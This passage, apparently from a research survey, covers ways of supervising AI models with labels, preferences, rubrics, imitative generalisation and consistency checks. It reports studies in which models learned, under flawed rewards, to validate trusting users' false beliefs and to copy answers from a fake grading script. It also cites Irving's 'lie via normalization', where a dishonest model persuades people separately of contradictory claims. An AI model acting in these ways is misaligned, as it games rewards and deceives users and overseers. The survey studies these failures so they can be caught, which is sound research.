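The general rubric did no better than chance. Both reports in a pair probably met most of its criteria, because the researchers had removed reports with obvious errors or poor organization and kept the two best for each query. The result therefore doesn't show that general claims about reports are false. As with the campaign messages, people's general knowledge is of little use when the options barely differ. The rubric also came from an earlier benchmark, and the 16 experts had no part in writing it.

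Making rubrics specific to the query was not enough by itself either. Rankings based on GPT-5's rubrics matched the experts' hardly more often than GPT-5's rankings without a rubric. Training a rubric writer on preferences, with a reward when its rubric ranked the experts' favourite first, gave a clearer improvement. Supervised training of the same smaller model on GPT-5's rubrics, without the preferences, reached only 59.6%.

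Rubrics from the trained rubric writer also worked better as rewards. A research system that scored 41.8 on a standard benchmark before training reached 42.9 with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the trained writer's. In this design, people provide only preferences and a model turns them into claims. The roughly 17,000 expert judgements take a lot of work to collect, but this is done only once, and the rubric writer can then handle new queries without more human work.

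Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed with each other, as a practical upper limit. This limit is probably too low, because the test labels are majority votes and a good rubric could match the majority more often than two individual experts match each other.

### Principles from people's reasons

Preferences can also mislead a model that tries to guess the claims behind them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes two replies to the nonsense message "I have a flurk in my glooben!" An annotator preferred the longer reply and explained in writing that the shorter one sounded dismissive. A reader who saw only the preference might conclude that the annotator wanted more detail.

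Bell and colleagues used such reasons to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. A language model rewrote people's reasons as general principles, grouped similar ones and kept those that best predicted people's preferences. Five of the ten principles came from this process, and the other five came from a separate survey that asked people which values AI should follow. Bell and colleagues compared this constitution with one of the same length that an earlier method inferred from preferences alone.

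Of 51 people who saw both constitutions, 41 said they would personally prefer the one with reasons and values. But the study can't show how much the reasons contributed. The survey of values may account for most of this preference. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the constitution with reasons and values, and these themes were several times more common in the survey than in the reasons for preferences. When other participants rated the principles one at a time, they had no clear preference for either set.

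The effects on trained models were also mixed. The researchers trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small model, one on each constitution, and the two scored almost identically on general knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% of replies from the other. The survey is again a likely cause, because people comparing ordinary replies rarely see dangerous ones and so have little chance to object to them. Collecting reasons only for everyday comparisons could therefore miss the claims that matter most in an emergency.

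### Splitting a budget

A developer doesn't have to spend everything on one kind of supervision. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide a fixed budget between labels and preferences. In their setting, two AI models have each guessed the answer for many cases. A person can either say which guess is closer to the truth, at a cost of 1, or find the true answer, at a cost of $\rho>1$. Knowing the true answer also settles which guess is closer, so a label includes the preference. With a budget $B$, the numbers of labels and separate preferences must satisfy

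$$\rho\,n_{\text{label}}+n_{\text{preference}}\le B$$

If a label costs 5, a preference costs 1 and the budget is 300, the developer could buy 60 labels, or 40 labels and 100 preferences. The method uses a small set of already labeled cases to estimate how precise the final result would be with each split. It can also direct the money to the cases where a label or preference would be most informative.

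Dong and colleagues find that at least some labels are necessary. Suppose the two models give a dangerous answer grades of 8 and 9, and the correct grade is 3. A clinician can truthfully say that 8 is closer, but the grader would still be far too generous after any number of similar comparisons. Whether to buy preferences as well depends on how much information they add for their price. If a label costs barely more than a preference, the developer should buy only labels.

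The analysis covers estimates of a particular quantity, such as the relationship between cautious wording and politeness, rather than the training of a whole model. It also leaves out structural claims. Labels and preferences require additional human effort for every case, while a claim takes the same effort to state whether the developer applies it to 100 answers or a million. But stating the same claim a second time adds much less than a second batch of labels. Claims should therefore get a larger share of the effort when the total is small than when it is large, and some of the remaining effort should go to labels that can reveal a wrong claim.

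### Which to ask for

None of the recent studies gives people equal time to provide labels, preferences and claims and then trains the same model on each. The choices below are therefore based on the older timed experiments, the newer results and the calculation for ten factors.

| Situation | What to ask people for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are very few examples, and people know the directions well | Direction claims | Ten correct signs can be worth dozens of labels |
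| One factor matters far more than the rest | An ordering claim about that factor | Signs with equal weights would badly underrate it |
| People are unsure of the directions | Labels, or grades for the same answer before and after an edit | One wrong sign in ten can cancel the advantage of claims |
| The model must judge whether an answer is good enough to use | Labels | Preferences, directions and orderings don't fix the absolute level |
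| Labels or real outcomes are plentiful | More of the same | The data can reveal both signs and sizes |
| People can recognize the better output but can't say in advance what makes it better | Preferences | General criteria may not separate two good outputs |
| Outputs differ in many ways at once, and people know why they prefer one | Preferences with reasons | A choice alone doesn't identify the feature behind it |
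| A model will write many new answers to the same questions | Rubrics for those questions, plus comparisons to find missing criteria | A criterion can score answers that nobody has read |
| Serious failures are rare in everyday examples | Direct questions about what the model must never do | Ordinary labels and preferences seldom cover such failures |

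## Supervising where people cannot judge the answers

Suppose a chatbot recommends a treatment for a disease that no doctor has treated. A clinician asked to grade the answer, or to compare it with another, can only judge how convincing it sounds. Training on such judgements can do harm. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

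A developer could instead train the model on questions people can judge and hope that it also answers harder ones well. But Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, points out that the model may learn to answer as a person would, even when it has the information to answer better. On every question people can check, this model would look the same as one that gives the best answers it can.

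People can make a structural claim without judging any individual answer. For example, they can know that a patient's chance of surviving a new disease for five years can't be higher than the chance of surviving it for one, even if they know neither chance. Researchers have proposed using such general beliefs to choose what a model learns, and have used them to catch models' mistakes.

### Learning the prior

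*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a set $D$ of cases with known answers and a set $D^*$ of new cases whose answers are unknown. For example, $D$ might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and $D^*$ questions about the next few years. The usual approach is to train a neural network on $D$ and run it on $D^*$. But many rules fit $D$ equally well. Technical details of training determine which one the network learns, and Christiano wants a person's beliefs to determine this instead.

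If $D$ were small, a person could read it all and forecast the new cases. If there were too many new cases, the person could forecast a random sample, and a model could learn to imitate those forecasts. The difficult situation is when $D$ contains billions of examples. Christiano then proposes searching for a written explanation $z$, a few pages of background such as trends, assumptions and estimates. People never have to read $D$. They only say how plausible $z$ is, and how likely an answer $y$ to a question $x$ would be if $z$ were true. The best explanation is

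$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

where $P_H$ is the person's probability. The first term is the person's prior for the explanation, and the second measures how well the explanation helps them predict the known answers.

Barnes calls the method imitative generalisation and describes a simplified version:

1. People judge the plausibility of some explanations, and judge how likely various answers are if an explanation is true. Two models learn to imitate these judgements.
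2. A search uses the two models to look for the explanation with the highest total score.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of explanation, people judge some of those too, and the models train on the new judgements.
4. People read the winning explanation $z^*$ and use it to answer a random sample of the new cases.
5. Another model learns to imitate these answers and handles the remaining cases.

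The model in the last step is trained on the same kind of case it is used on, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from old cases to new ones. People do that extrapolation with the help of $z^*$.

In most of the methods described so far, respondents had to come up with the claims. Here a search generates the claims, and people only judge and apply them, so the search could find a useful claim that nobody would have thought of.

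### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photos of dogs. The people labelling them are familiar with dogs but don't know every breed. In the training photos, all the huskies stand on snow, while some of the new photos show huskies on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any photo with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the training photos equally well, but the second fails when a husky is on grass.

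Suppose there are 100 training photos, and either explanation leads a person to give the correct label a probability of 95% each time. Suppose also that the person gives the first explanation a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 100,000. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Explanation | Log prior | Log likelihood of the 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
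| A husky is any dog on snow | −11.5 | −5.1 | −16.6 |

The labels fit the explanations equally well, so the person chooses between them using their prior. The chosen explanation also implies an invariance: changing the background doesn't change the breed. People who use it to label a husky on grass get the right answer.

Labels can still correct a bad prior if they are more likely under the correct explanation. Suppose "husky" meant any dog on snow, and the training set included poodles on snow labeled "husky". If each such label has a probability of 95% under the snow explanation and 5% under the other, it adds 2.9 to the natural log of the odds for the snow explanation. Three of these photos would outweigh the prior's thousand-to-one odds against it.

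Dog breeds are an easy case, since people know what makes two dogs the same kind of animal. The method would be more useful in a field where people know less, but their priors would also be less reliable there.

### Explanations too large to read

A few pages can't hold everything a large neural network learns from billions of examples. Barnes notes that describing what a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text, and that it's even less clear how to explain protein folding in words. Christiano considers explanations trillions of words long. Reading one trillion words nonstop at 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years.

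Christiano argues that nobody has to read the whole explanation $z$. In debate, two models argue about a case and quote short passages from $z$, and a person judges the argument. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones and answers them with help from models. Another model could produce any passage of $z$ on request, so nobody has to write it all down.

The search was already likely to be harder than training a network on $D$ directly, and these additions make it harder still. If it is too hard, developers will use the ordinary network. Christiano was excited about the idea but wrote that the post was nowhere near a convincing argument that it was feasible. In later comments under the post, he was less optimistic about compressing a huge explanation into a small model. To compete with a neural network, $z$ might have to look a lot like the network's weights, and making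 those understandable to a person could be the original problem in another form.

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that the model that imitates people's answers could give catastrophic answers so rarely that training would probably miss them. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophic answer is about 10% over 1,000 answers in training, but about 63% over the next 10,000 in use. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

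### Judging an explanation piece by piece

Even if people can look up any passage of $z$, the formula still needs the plausibility of the whole text. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that people could work this out from the plausibility of the parts. In *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving gives the example of four differently worded sentences that all say a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because they are either all true or all false. Multiplying the four probabilities would give 0.66. Adding the unrelated sentence "Tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers the probability that every sentence is true to about 0.81.

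There may be no natural way to group sentences by meaning so that one can multiply across the groups, because a language model can produce a chain of sentences that gradually changes topic from huskies to tomatoes.

People usually cope by considering a few statements at a time. Probabilities for small sets of statements can't always be enough to estimate the whole, though Irving hopes they might be. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the statements are "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the coins match". Any two of them are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the third statement is instead "the coins differ", each pair still has a probability of 1/4, but all three can't be true together. Someone who checked only single statements and pairs couldn't tell the possible explanation from the impossible one.

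Rohin Shah replied to Irving that ordinary debate might solve the problem. If two models disagree about the probability of $z$, they can split $z$ in half and repeat with the half they disagree about until they reach a single sentence. Irving objected that the person would then have to judge how likely that sentence is given all the others, which could be just as hard. Shah saw this as a normal debate in which the models can quote the rest of $z$ as a reference work. Neither could say in detail what such a debate would look like, and Irving took that as some evidence that a workable method might not exist.

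Irving didn't think the estimate had to be exact. If researchers understood how an approximation fails, they could leave a safety margin, as engineers do with rounding errors in computer arithmetic. The system could also decline to answer questions it couldn't resolve.

People who judge each answer separately can also miss a contradiction. In separate conversations, a dishonest model might persuade people that each of ten mutually exclusive possibilities has a 30% chance, which adds up to 300%. Irving calls this strategy "lie via normalization". In a related example, borrowed from the economist Tyler Cowen, economic stimulus is assumed to make sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage only if it responds weakly. A model could recommend both policies to different people without either noticing the conflict. Evan Hubinger suggests letting a model's opponent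 in a debate quote what that model would have said in answer to another question.

### Plausible explanations that the model doesn't use

A model can give a sensible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. Imitative generalisation partly avoids this because people use $z$ to make predictions, and a $z$ that sounds attractive but doesn't help them predict the known answers gets a low score. But the model in the last step copies only people's answers, and may reach them by different reasoning.

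The problem is worse if $z$ is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this part detects a dog's ears". Barnes considers this option because some knowledge is hard to put into words. But somebody could label a part that really detects snow a "husky detector", and the training photos would fit just as well. Barnes hopes people would find the label implausible once they saw that ears, tail and fur had no effect on that part. They would have to understand the network well enough to notice this, and it isn't clear what kind of notes would make that possible.

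### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have tested the whole method on questions that people can't judge, but one part of it exists on a small scale. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) fits a prior over explanations in ordinary language directly to human judgements. People don't have to write any explanations, and the program translates each explanation into code to work out how well it fits the data. The program was designed to learn from a few examples as people do, so the work doesn't show that a human prior gives good answers where people lack experience.

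The closest recent experiment, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026), stores what a model learns as readable instructions. The researchers ran a language model on many examples and showed its answers and rewards to a second model, which wrote better instructions. They repeated this and kept the instructions that earned the most reward. All three tasks had deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the model earned more reward by agreeing with a user's false beliefs when the user was trusting, but not when the user was sceptical.

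The resulting instructions often described the bad strategy openly. In the task with trusting users, they told the model to debunk a sceptic's suspicions and validate a believer's. When the researchers had a language model delete such passages, bad behaviour became less common and performance by the intended standard improved. A commenter noted that this closely resembled imitative generalisation, and knew of no experiments on imitative generalisation itself.

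The results also support two of the objections. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned the model as much reward as training its weights with reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to write down. Innocent-looking text could still cause bad behaviour. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy answers from a fake grading script more often, and someone judging that sentence by its plausibility might well have kept it.

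The experiment differs from imitative generalisation in important ways. A language model followed the instructions, whereas people use the explanation in imitative generalisation. Biddulph and colleagues also removed the objectionable parts after the search, so plausibility didn't influence what the search found.

### Consistency checks without known answers

General claims are easier to use for finding mistakes than for choosing what a model learns. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for groups of inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a relation $P$ between the inputs guarantees a relation $Q$ between the correct answers, then a model $g$ should satisfy

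$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\ \Rightarrow\ Q\big(g(x_1),g(x_2),\dots\big)$$

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. At least one forecast is wrong, but we can't tell which.

The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each of these changes should leave its assessment essentially the same:

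| Change | Positions tested | Assessment differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. A novice can see that the program made a mistake in each of them without knowing the correct assessment. A search for inconsistencies found up to nine times more very large failures than random sampling did.

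Fluri and colleagues also asked language models for forecasts. They checked some of these against claims about direction, such as that the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower over time. GPT-4 strongly violated such claims on 16% of the questions. For 78 of 1,560 defendants in a legal test, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

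Fixing one kind of inconsistency didn't fix the others. The researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, with these results:

| Rule | Strong violations before | Strong violations after |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

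The increases amount to about five questions each, so they could be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement spread.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against each for 40 cents. The two bets cost 80 cents and at least one pays a dollar, so the trader makes at least 20 cents. The paper uses a more careful version of this calculation to measure violations of ten consistency rules on the same scale.

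More consistent models generally made better forecasts. Forecasting error correlated most closely with violations of the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the check on opposite events. All ten rules combined gave 0.62 and 0.49, not far above the correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 between forecasting error and the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam. Much of the relationship may therefore exist because more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

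### Consistent and wrong

A consistency check can prove that there is a mistake, but it can't prove that the answers are right. Suppose an event happens. Someone who gave it a 20% chance of happening and an 80% chance of not happening was consistent, but the squared error of the first forecast is 0.64. Someone who said 85% and 25% was inconsistent, because the two add up to 110%, but the squared error is only about 0.02.

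Paleka and colleagues note that a model could pass several of their checks by answering 50% to everything. When they adjusted one model's forecasts to be more consistent, the forecasts did better on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules or in accuracy. The researchers expect that it would be hard to pass many varied checks without a coherent picture of the world, so a developer should keep some rules out of training and use them only for testing. Penalizing inconsistency during training can also make a wrong answer more stable.

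Some researchers have nonetheless gotten good results by training models on consistency. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that obey simple logical rules and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. This method clearly beat training on human labels at guessing an author's gender from their writing, which language models do much better than people. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels also performed about as well as the version trained with human supervision.

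*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text gives a model a prior over possible sets of answers, and the most coherent set is the one this prior makes most likely. The method therefore uses the model's prior where Christiano wanted to use a person's, and it can go wrong if some other pattern fits the model's prior better than truth does.

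Canavan and colleagues tested whether this happens. In one test, they altered the punctuation or tense of solutions to maths problems, or had a character in the prompt agree with one of the solutions. In another, they asked which political statements were factually correct, when the statements also differed in leaning. Most methods picked up the most prominent feature instead of the one the researchers had asked for, and no method was reliable. Adding labelled examples from an easier task, or combining several predictors, helped only partly.

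Logical rules alone can't prevent this. A statement and its opposite can't both be true, and a typical conservative is also unlikely to agree with both. A model that sorts statements by what a conservative would say can therefore pass the check on opposites as easily as one that sorts them by truth.

### Claims people can defend

The checks above work because people have reasons for the rules that don't depend on recognizing a good answer. The rules of chess guarantee that swapping the two players' positions changes nothing important. Other claims feel just as obvious but come from experience with familiar cases:

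| Subject | Claim people can defend | Claim that may only be habit |
|---|---|---|
| A chess position too complex for any person | Swapping the two players' positions doesn't change the chances of the player to move | The player with more pieces is winning |
| A disease nobody has treated | Five-year survival can't be higher than one-year survival | A higher dose works better |
| A forecast for 2040 | The total number of people who have ever climbed Everest won't fall | The number who climb it each year will keep rising |

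The difference can be subtle. Turning a chessboard around leaves most patterns unchanged, but pawns move in only one direction, so Fluri and colleagues used only boards without pawns or castling for this test. Even the rule about the 100-metre record has an exception, because officials can annul a record for doping. The rule about bail depends on a judgement about what the law should do, so people can defend it without claiming that logic requires it.

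An analyst can ask respondents why a claim should hold in the new domain, and not accept "it always has" as a reason. The analyst can also ask what would have to be different there for the claim to fail. A clinician might defend the claim about higher doses by explaining how the drug works, but would then have to say whether the same mechanism operates in the new disease. If nobody knows, the analyst should record "don't know". People often misjudge the direction of an effect even in familiar subjects, so their confidence about an unfamiliar subject is weak evidence.

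The claims that are easiest to defend often rule out few wrong answers. Survival forecasts of 90% after one year and 80% after five obey the rule that survival can't rise over time, even if the true figures are 30% and 10%. Stronger claims would rule out more, but they usually rest on experience that people don't have. Some claims also become impossible to apply. The clinician can still say that a correct warning never lowers the grade, but nobody can use that claim without knowing whether a warning is correct.

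Researchers could measure how serious this problem is in a field where experts know the answers. In medicine, for example, they could ask laypeople for claims about questions that laypeople can't judge, train a model on those claims, and have doctors grade the model's answers. Comparing claims that people could justify with claims they merely found obvious would show whether the distinction helps in practice.
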